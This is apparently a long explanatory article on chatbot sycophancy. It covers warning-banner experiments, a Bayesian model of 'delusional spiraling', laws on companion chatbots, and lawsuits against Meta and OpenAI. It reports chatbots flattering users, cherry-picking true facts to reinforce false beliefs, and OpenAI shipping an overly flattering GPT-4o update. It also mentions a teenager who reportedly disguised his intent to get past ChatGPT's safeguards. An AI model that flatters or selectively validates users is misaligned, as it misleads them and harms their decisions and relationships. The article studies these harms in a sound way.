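Telling people that they were talking to an AI made no measurable difference to any outcome, presumably because they already knew. The two stronger warnings slightly changed what people thought of the chatbot. An effect of −0.18 means there is about a 55% chance that a randomly picked person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than someone who saw no banner.

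But neither warning reliably changed how people judged their own behaviour or whether they intended to make amends. The man would be slightly more suspicious of the chatbot and about as sure as before that his sister was to blame. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings could offer "a false sense of protection", because a company or regulator that only asked people how much they trusted the chatbot would conclude that the warning had worked.

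### What the intervals leave open

The experiment does not prove that the warnings are useless. Before running it, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. They would treat a result as evidence of no meaningful benefit only if its confidence interval excluded benefits of that size or larger.

Two of the six results clearly pass that test, showing that neither the plain AI label nor the warning about harm made people meaningfully more willing to make amends. The interval for the AI label's effect on feeling in the right reaches 0.15, which is on the borderline. The other three intervals go past 0.15. The warning about flattery could have reduced people's sense of being in the right by as much as 0.19, and the warning about harm could have reduced it by as much as 0.20. The warning about flattery could also have raised willingness to make amends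 by as much as 0.17.

Both of the stronger warnings also moved that feeling in the helpful direction by about the same amount. Their average effect is roughly −0.085, with an interval from about −0.18 to 0.01. This is consistent with a small real benefit, but it could also be due to chance.

The contrast between perception and influence is also less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warning about harm lowered belief in the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and the sense of being in the right by 0.09, which was not. These effects are nearly the same size, and a very small difference in size can be enough to make one effect significant and the other not.

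The intervals that Cheng and colleagues published for their live chats imply that flattery raised the intention to return by about 0.3 standard deviations and the sense of being in the right by about 0.6. The warning about flattery would therefore offset about half of the first effect but only about an eighth of the second. Its effect on willingness to make amends is harder to judge. Flattery lowered that willingness by only about 0.26, so a benefit of 0.17, at the optimistic end of the warning's interval, would make up about two-thirds of the loss. These comparisons are rough because they combine two experiments and use a critical chatbot as the baseline.

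The design of the banner experiment limits what it can show in other ways:

- Everyone had a single conversation and answered questions straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether a warning sinks in over weeks or whether people stop seeing it.
- The researchers instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". It also could not suggest apologising unless the user asked about it. A warning might work differently with a chatbot that flatters only some of the time.
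- No group talked to a chatbot that didn't flatter. The experiment therefore can't show how much the flattery influenced these particular people, or whether a warning would also make them distrust a fair reply.

The lower intention to return could be the most useful result. If people did go back less often, they would have fewer flattering conversations, even if each one influenced them as much as before. But this was only an intention, and people may not act on it when they are upset late at night.

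### The same pattern in political conversations

Political opinions are a different test because they depend less on how people see themselves. In earlier experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. The first experiment involved 1,083 Americans discussing gun control, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterward. However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that these experiments found no effect on attitudes from standard models without instructions to flatter.

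Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, tested whether warning labels protect people in such conversations. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause. Warnings have therefore failed in two experiments on quite different subjects, which makes it less likely that the banners failed only because people are especially defensive about their own quarrels.

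### How a perfect reasoner can still go wrong

People might ignore a warning because they are careless or vain. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether someone with neither fault would be safe. It simulates conversations between a chatbot and a mathematical model of a user who weighs every piece of evidence correctly, following Bayes' rule.

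An invented example shows why suspicion ought to help. A shop owner thinks a second shop has an even chance of succeeding. She asks a chatbot to look into five aspects of the plan, and it reports good news on each. Suppose an honest chatbot would report good news two-thirds of the time if the plan were sound and one-third of the time if it were not. Good news is then twice as likely if the plan is sound, so each report doubles her odds if she trusts the chatbot completely. Five reports raise them from even to 32 to 1, which makes her 97% sure that the shop would succeed.

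Now suppose she had started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the chatbot always agrees with people. A chatbot like that would give five favourable reports whatever the truth. An honest one would do so 13.2% of the time if the plan were sound (⅔ multiplied by itself five times) and 0.4% of the time if it were not. Her calculation is:

- If the plan is sound, the chance of five favourable reports is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.132 = 0.566.
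- If the plan is unsound, the chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.502.

The ratio is about 1.13 to 1, so she is only 53% sure of her plan. She is now about 94% sure that the chatbot is a flatterer. If she believed a warning, it would work almost perfectly for her.

Flattery is harder to detect in real chatbots, because they don't agree every time. Suppose the sixth report is unfavourable. The shop owner had considered only two possibilities, a chatbot that always agrees and an honest one, and she can now rule out the first. She therefore has to treat all six reports as honest, including the earlier praise, and her odds rise from 1.13:1 to 16:1.

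The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model is more careful. She starts by treating every rate of flattery, from never to always, as equally likely, and revises her estimate after each reply. She would not jump to the shop owner's conclusion, but she also can't dismiss the praise so completely, because a chatbot that flatters half the time is still informative the other half. After the same five favourable reports, her odds would be about 1.8 to 1. That shift is modest, but it comes from only five replies, and the simulated conversations ran for 100 rounds.

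In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot picks a piece of evidence to show her. When it flatters, it picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she just gave. This shifts her belief, which makes her more likely to repeat that opinion in the next round, and the chatbot then supports it again. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of something false. They ran 10,000 conversations for each rate of flattery.

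A trusting user almost never spiralled with an impartial chatbot, but she spiralled in half of the conversations with one that always flattered. The informed user spiralled much less often at every rate of flattery. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies were flattering, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that range, the risk fell because the flattery became obvious. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that today's leading models flatter 50% to 70% of the time, which is around the rate at which flattery becomes easier to detect.

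Making the chatbot truthful did not solve the problem either, because a chatbot that states only facts can still select the ones that support the user's view. For the informed user, a flattering chatbot that did this was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selected facts make flattery harder to detect.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports a similar result in real people. In the experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, beginning with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8, 10, 12, a true example of the rule that also fits the wrong guess. When the chatbot chose examples to fit people's guesses, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 5.9% with an ordinary chatbot and 29.5% with randomly chosen examples. Nobody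 warned the participants, so the experiment supports the account of how people go wrong but can't show whether a warning would help.

The model is still more favourable to warnings than the banner experiment, since it predicts that warning people would prevent many spirals, though not all. The user in the model remembers the warning in every round and calculates perfectly what it implies, which no real person does. But she hears about the world only from the chatbot, whereas real people can ring a friend or consult another source, as Allan Brooks eventually did. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to think he was living in a false universe, both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them but went on believing it.

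### Why knowing may not be resisting

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings, whereas a warning works on deliberate judgement. This idea fits their finding that none of the banners changed how much people felt understood and cared for. It also fits older research, which found that flattery between people influences behaviour even when the recipient recognises it as insincere.

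In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied tone, a warm, human-sounding reply influenced people no more than a neutral, machine-like one. If feelings are the reason for the effect, a friendly tone might be expected to strengthen it, but perhaps being told they were right was enough to make people feel understood, whatever the tone. Researchers could test the role of feelings by having people discuss either their own quarrel or a stranger's, with and without a warning. If the warning worked only for the stranger's quarrel, the wish to feel justified would be a likely reason it failed for people's own.

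People may also believe the warning applies to others but not to themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. The man may agree that chatbots flatter people and still think the chatbot is right in his case. A pop-up linked to software that detects flattery might overcome this by showing him that a particular reply had not considered his sister's side. A trial could compare this kind of warning with a fixed banner and ask participants how much they think flattery affects them and other people.

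Ibrahim and colleagues' third suggestion is that a warning gives people a false sense of understanding the chatbot, which makes them rely on it more. They cite two studies for this, but one of them, the Estonian school trial, is poor support because pupils who read about ChatGPT's weaknesses accepted slightly fewer wrong answers. To test the idea properly, researchers could ask people to predict which replies will be flattering. The explanation would look stronger if a warning made people more confident in their predictions but no more accurate, and those people then relied on the chatbot more.

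A simpler explanation may be that people who discount the flattery still lack a franker answer. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Researchers could test this explanation by giving one group only the warning and another the warning plus a short account of how the other person might see the conflict. If only the second group became more willing to apologise, not having that perspective would matter more than failing to suspect flattery.

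Some people notice the flattery and don't mind it. Chandra and colleagues quote a participant in earlier research who said a chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* reports that some users on a ChatGPT forum defended constant validation by comparing it to established principles of psychotherapy. A warning gives these users no new information. For them, a trial would have to measure an outcome they themselves care about, such as whether they and the other person in a dispute were on speaking terms a month later.

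All of these tests would be more informative if they included a chatbot that doesn't flatter as a comparison. Researchers could randomly assign people to a flattering or a balanced chatbot, each with or without a warning. If the warning weakened only the flattering chatbot's influence, it would be helping people tell good advice from bad. If it weakened both chatbots' influence equally, it would only be making people more suspicious of chatbot advice in general, even when a chatbot had rightly advised the man to ring his sister.

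## Do these tools let developers off the hook?

A warning can help the company that displays it even if it barely changes what users do. If a user is harmed, the company can argue that the user knew the risk and had the means to manage it. How much that argument should count depends on who caused the harm, who could most easily have prevented it and who is legally liable. These are separate questions, and offering a tool doesn't settle any of them.

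### Cause, prevention and liability

The man who stopped returning his sister's calls and the chatbot both helped cause the rift. He told the chatbot only half the story, and its reply supported him. A label above the chat would have given him a reason to be cautious, but if he had ignored the label, the reply would have done the same damage.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For flattery, that is probably the developer, because one change to the model reaches every user, whereas self-regulation takes up each user's time. If a tenth of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users spent ten minutes each setting up a limit, they would spend more than 13 million hours on it. But users can prevent some other harms more easily than developers can, because only the user knows what he left out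 of his story, and a student knows better than OpenAI whether she is supposed to write an essay unaided.

Developers are not always legally liable for harm they could have prevented. An adult who falls out with his sister after a chatbot flatters him probably has no legal claim, even if the developer could easily have prevented the flattery. But a company can owe damages for harm the user helped cause. In California, where families have brought many of the chatbot lawsuits, a person's own carelessness normally reduces the damages rather than ruling them out.

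### Who has to do the work

User-side tools are hardest to use for people with the least self-control or the poorest judgement. Users have to notice the problem, find the tool, choose sensible settings and then stick to them when they least want to. Allcott and colleagues report that more than half of the participants in the Phone Dashboard study felt they used their phones too much, but just under a quarter were interested in setting time limits on apps. Participants also consistently underestimated their future use, so some would not have known they needed a limit. The limits were most helpful for people with more signs of addiction, but only after researchers had guided everyone through the setup.

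Flattery adds to the difficulty because it distorts the judgement a user needs to use the tool well. A break reminder, for example, would have left it to Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had already misled, to decide when to stop.

Gambling companies have for years offered similar tools, such as weekly deposit limits, under the name "responsible gambling". In a randomised trial of about 4,300 online slot-machine players, published in 2019, Ekaterina Ivanova and her colleagues found that prompting players to set a deposit limit of their choice did not reduce their losses, possibly because they could choose a limit too high to affect them. Norway's state gambling company instead caps every customer's monthly losses. This doesn't depend on customers' self-control, although a determined gambler can still use a foreign website.

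In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2022) criticise remedies that target individuals in general. They distinguish remedies that try to change individual behaviour (the "i-frame") from those that change the system people live in (the "s-frame"). A break reminder is an i-frame remedy, and a ban on chatbots that make users feel guilty for leaving is an s-frame remedy. Both researchers had long believed that behavioural science could solve social problems cheaply by helping individuals, but they now think they were mistaken. They call the results of this approach "disappointingly modest" and argue that it has led researchers to treat policy problems as problems of personal behaviour.

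In a reply to critics, Chater and Loewenstein add that companies opposed to systemic change have long promoted individual remedies as a tactic. The Communication Initiative's summary of their argument gives the example of the oil company BP, which presented climate change as a problem for individual citizens to solve. A company's tool can have the same effect even without such a motive. A team that wants to help users may build a dashboard because it doesn't require changing the model, and managers may then feel that they have dealt with the problem.

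### Do small remedies displace larger ones?

If people see a weak tool as a substitute for stronger measures, offering it could do harm even when it helps a few users. In 2017, the economist Richard Thaler pointed out that critics had little evidence for this, which helped prompt the six experiments in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019). Participants said whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Some could also choose a "nudge", a small change to how choices are presented, which would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out.

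| Who answered and how | Supported the tax without the nudge | Supported the tax with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 201 adults | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with a larger sample | 72% | 63% |
| Adults told that the tax would be painful | 45% | 26% |
| The same, but with a nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| Public policy graduates, asked about the tax first or the nudge first | 76% | 59% |

People could choose both policies, so they didn't have to give up the tax. On its own, the fall in the second row could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is fairly consistent. The pension nudge made no difference, which suggests that people weren't just reluctant to approve two policies at once. They seem to have thought that the green nudge partly solved the problem.

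In the last experiment, 60% of people who considered the nudge first supported the tax. When the researchers also explained that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, support for the tax rose to 72%, while support for the nudge hardly changed. Similarly, if a chatbot company published the small effect of its break reminder, the reminder might be less likely to displace stronger measures.

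These were hypothetical choices about energy, and it isn't clear that anyone has run a similar experiment on chatbots. In 2021, however, the psychologist Gregg Sparkman and his colleagues reported that focusing on people's own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and could increase it. Their studies concerned personal behaviour rather than nudges, so their results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. Researchers could test for displacement with chatbots by telling a random half of participants about break reminders, then asking everyone whether they support a ban on designs that foster dependence.

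California's recent laws are consistent with either view. An earlier version of the state's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, would have required companies to take reasonable steps against manipulative tactics for keeping users engaged, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Another California Legislature analysis describes a version that required independent audits and banned reward systems that foster addictive use. An industry coalition opposed the bill. The final law includes none of these duties, but it does require a break reminder.

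This looks like displacement, although legislators drop parts of bills for many reasons. But the reminder did not prevent further regulation. In September 2026, less than a year after SB 243 became law, California's governor signed another law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children every year and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

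Meta's child-safety settlement with most US states, which a judge approved in August 2026, also combines user-side tools with product changes. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit across Instagram and Facebook that teenagers can lift only with a parent's permission. Meta will also block most features from midnight to 6 a.m. and hide like counts by default. But teenagers or their parents have to turn off autoplay or replace the personalised feed themselves.

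Critics such as Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, wanted Meta to focus more on changing what it recommends to teenagers than on limiting their time. In an interview for Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, he compared the time limit to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day. The comparison may be too harsh, because some of what teenagers see on Instagram does them good, but it illustrates how a limit reduces the time a teenager spends with a harmful feed without making the feed less harmful.

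### The case for leaving the choice with users

Many adults use chatbots heavily and benefit from it. A rule that cut everyone's use would make work harder for a programmer who relies on Claude to test her code. If she decides to take a break at six o'clock, a reminder helps her do so. A company or government doesn't know enough about her work to make that decision for her.

Overuse varies widely between users, which strengthens this argument. In the phone study, it ranged from under ten minutes a day for some participants to over 100 for others. A single limit for everyone would annoy people who had no problem and might still be too loose for those who did. Allcott and colleagues conclude that tools people can choose and adjust may suit digital addiction better than broad, uniform rules. They also stress that people can use a service more than they would like and still get a lot of value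 from it.

Regulators who want to ban harmful designs also face the difficulty that the same feature can harm some users and not others. A feature may keep people using a product because they enjoy it or because they can't easily stop. Time spent rises in both cases, but users would choose in advance to keep the feature only in the first. When a companion app remembers a user's exam and asks how it went, for example, either could be true, depending on the user. A self-regulation tool lets users decide for themselves, provided that they can still judge how the app affects them.

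A company can also add a tool quickly. OpenAI introduced its break reminder about two months before California's governor signed SB 243. Lawsuits usually take much longer. Kaley, who won a case against Meta and Google in 2026, started using YouTube at six and was 20 when the jury reached its verdict. New restrictions can also face constitutional objections. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers argued the settlement's terms would not have survived such a challenge if a law or court had imposed them.

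These arguments justify making good tools available, but they don't justify making them weak or leaving the product as it is. Respect for adults' choices seems to favour stronger tools, since an adult who wants Instagram to lock her out after two hours is also making a choice. Meta will let adults use some of the new controls, such as daily reminders, but Ortutay and Grantham-Philips report that adults can't opt into the full set of teenage protections.

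Governments can combine user-side tools with duties on companies. A law can require companies to offer a tool, specify how it must work and let people sue if it is missing. The law's effect then depends largely on which tool it requires.

### What the new laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. If a company knows that a user is under 18, it must by default show them a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, telling them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. For users of any age, the company must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring people at risk to crisis services.

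The reminder requirement is modest. A 15-year-old who talked to a companion for two hours and 50 minutes every night would never have to see one. Someone who talked for 14 hours without a break, roughly Brooks's daily average, would see four. Disclosing that the chatbot is AI may add little, since a similar label had no measurable effect on adults in the banner experiment.

The law's reporting rules also won't show whether the reminders work. From July 2027, companies must report how often they refer users to crisis services and what procedures they follow for suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to report how many children saw a break reminder or what those children did next.

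SB 243 is stronger on liability. A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law also explicitly preserves companies' duties under other laws. A company could still cite its reminders as evidence that it took reasonable care, but complying with SB 243 would not by itself protect it from a negligence claim.

New York began with a similar approach. Since November 2025, it has required companion apps to tell users of all ages, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a human. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a different kind of law, S9051B. According to Xinhua, it prohibits chatbot features that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or involve sexually explicit conversation with minors. LaCasse counts 12 categories of prohibited features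 in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

The New York law focuses on companion chatbots but also covers products that aren't sold as companions, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post based on the bill's text. The ban also applies when a company hasn't checked a user's age, so an adult who declines an age check should get the restricted version too. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Penalties could also include shutting down the chatbot, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

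China's internet regulator published a draft rule in December 2025 that combines tools for users with limits on developers. It would require chatbots that imitate human personalities to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It would also require companion services to let users leave easily and would forbid companies from making dependence a design goal.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the user sees | What the company must change |
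|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, signed October 2025 | Mostly known minors | Break reminder every three hours | Procedures on suicide and self-harm; limits on sexual content for minors |
| New York companion law, in force from November 2025 | All users | Notice every three hours that the companion isn't human | Procedures on suicide and self-harm |
| New York S9051B, in force from January 2027 | Minors and users of unchecked age | An age check | Must remove 12 kinds of unsafe feature |
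| China's draft rule, December 2025 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Break reminder after two hours | An easy exit; no design aimed at dependence |

S9051B places much less of the burden on a lonely 14-year-old than SB 243 does. It requires the company to stop encouraging her to depend on the chatbot, rather than relying on her to stop when a pop-up appears. It is hard to tell whether a chatbot is building dependency or only responding kindly, and a court may have to decide. S9051B does not protect adults who have confirmed their age.

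### The user's conduct as a defence

Kaley's case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, tested how far a company can rely on a user's own behaviour. She testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and that she became depressed and withdrew from friends and family. Her lawyers argued that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications made the apps defective. They avoided blaming particular posts because US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish.

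The companies replied that her problems had many causes, including abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The legal website Exlitem reports that they also pointed to their parental controls and denied responsibility for individual users' actions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the jury that if people weren't having a good experience, "why would they keep using the product?" (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) carries the full account.)

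Zuckerberg's question implies that continued use shows satisfaction. The phone study is evidence against this, since participants gave up money to keep a tool that stopped them using apps they kept opening. People who value a service can also use it more than they want to. Kaley's continued use of Instagram therefore couldn't settle whether it harmed her, though neither point proves that it did.

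In March 2026 the jury awarded her $6 million, half of it to punish the companies, and made Meta responsible for 70%. Ten of the 12 jurors sided with her on every question about negligence and failure to warn, according to Good Morning America. They only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her distress, not that the apps were its only cause. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies had appealed by mid-July, as reported in ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict shows that parental controls don't guarantee a successful defence, but it has not settled the law.

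OpenAI has relied more directly on a user's conduct. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, his family sued the company in August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him practical help and offered to write a suicide note. In its November answer, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that to the extent anything had caused his death, the cause included his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It also argued that he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT while underage.

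According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get past its safeguards. If that is right, OpenAI did more than leave a warning in a settings menu. But his death after more than 100 such messages is also good evidence that they weren't working. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its flattery and safety.

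The two sides disagree partly about what a developer should expect. A teenager who says a dangerous question is for a story is deceiving the chatbot, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to try this. After the family sued, OpenAI added parental controls and alerts that notify parents when their child may be in distress. These came too late for Raine, and they work only if a parent sets them up.

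Legal responsibility was still unsettled in December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes several families' efforts to hold OpenAI responsible in a San Francisco court. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits.

Weak safety tools can also count against a company. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had no basis for claiming its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states accuse it of maintaining a façade of safety and say users can easily get around some safeguards. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. These are allegations, but they suggest that advertising a tool that doesn't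 work is risky. In March, a New Mexico jury had already ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms.

### Withdrawing a model that flattered everyone

Developers can correct a chatbot's behaviour without relying on users to adjust it, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT became unusually flattering. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and supporting risky decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later. Users got the fix without having to find a setting, write a custom instruction or notice the flattery.

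OpenAI had also caused the problem. It later wrote that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Ordinary users could not have fixed the training or compared the new model with the old one before its release.

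However, withdrawing the update only restored the previous version of GPT-4o, which still flattered people. Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT began in May 2025, after OpenAI had removed it. Developers also have to recognise a problem before they can fix it, and flattery that builds up over a million words is harder to spot than praise for a ridiculous business plan.

Users may also resist a franker chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and OpenAI quickly made the old model available again to paying customers. Many people also preferred the flattering chatbot in the three-chatbot comparison described earlier. A company that makes its chatbot franker therefore risks losing customers to a more flattering rival, and those who leave won't benefit from the added frankness.

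This is an argument for rules that apply to every company. Meta made a similar point when it urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt time limits, arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Meta also had a financial interest, because about 30% of its $18 billion settlement depends on the two companies adopting comparable measures and making matching payments.

Changes to the model can't prevent all harmful reliance either, so some users will still need a tool of their own after the developer has done its part. A lonely woman could still spend an evening talking to a perfectly honest chatbot when she might have seen a friend. The chatbot might encourage her to ring someone, but she would still have to do it. Developers can also overcorrect, as in the experiment where an instruction against sycophancy made GPT-4.1 side against the user.

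### Telling a real tool from a cover

A company that expects its tool to work should be willing to publish the results. For a break reminder, those would ideally come from a randomised trial like the one proposed earlier for ChatGPT. Even a disappointing result would be useful, because users would then know not to rely on the reminder.

The company should judge the tool by the harm it is meant to reduce. For emotional dependence, that could be distress when the chatbot is unavailable. For overreliance, it could be how many wrong answers people accept and how many right ones they reject. Counting the people who switch the tool on is not enough, and measuring public trust, as TikTok allegedly did to judge its teenage time limit, is worse. Béjar praised the age checks in Meta's settlement for including targets and independent testing, because he wants Meta "measured on effectiveness, not effort".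 The same standard would suit a chatbot's safety tools.

A company's default settings show whom it expects to limit use. Instagram's "take a break" prompt reached very few teenagers when they had to turn it on. Meta later made it the default, but teenagers could still swipe it away. The two-hour limit in the settlement is much stronger because only a parent can lift it. For adults, a reasonable default might be a reminder that they can turn off, with a hard limit or a 20-minute wait available to anyone who asks. If Claude's optional quiet hours included such a wait, users who turned them on could no longer bypass them with one click.

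Developers should also change the feature that makes the tool necessary. If a companion app suggests a break after an hour and then begs the user to stay, the reminder is mostly for show. A break reminder would have much less to overcome in an app like Flourish, which did not try to stop people from leaving.
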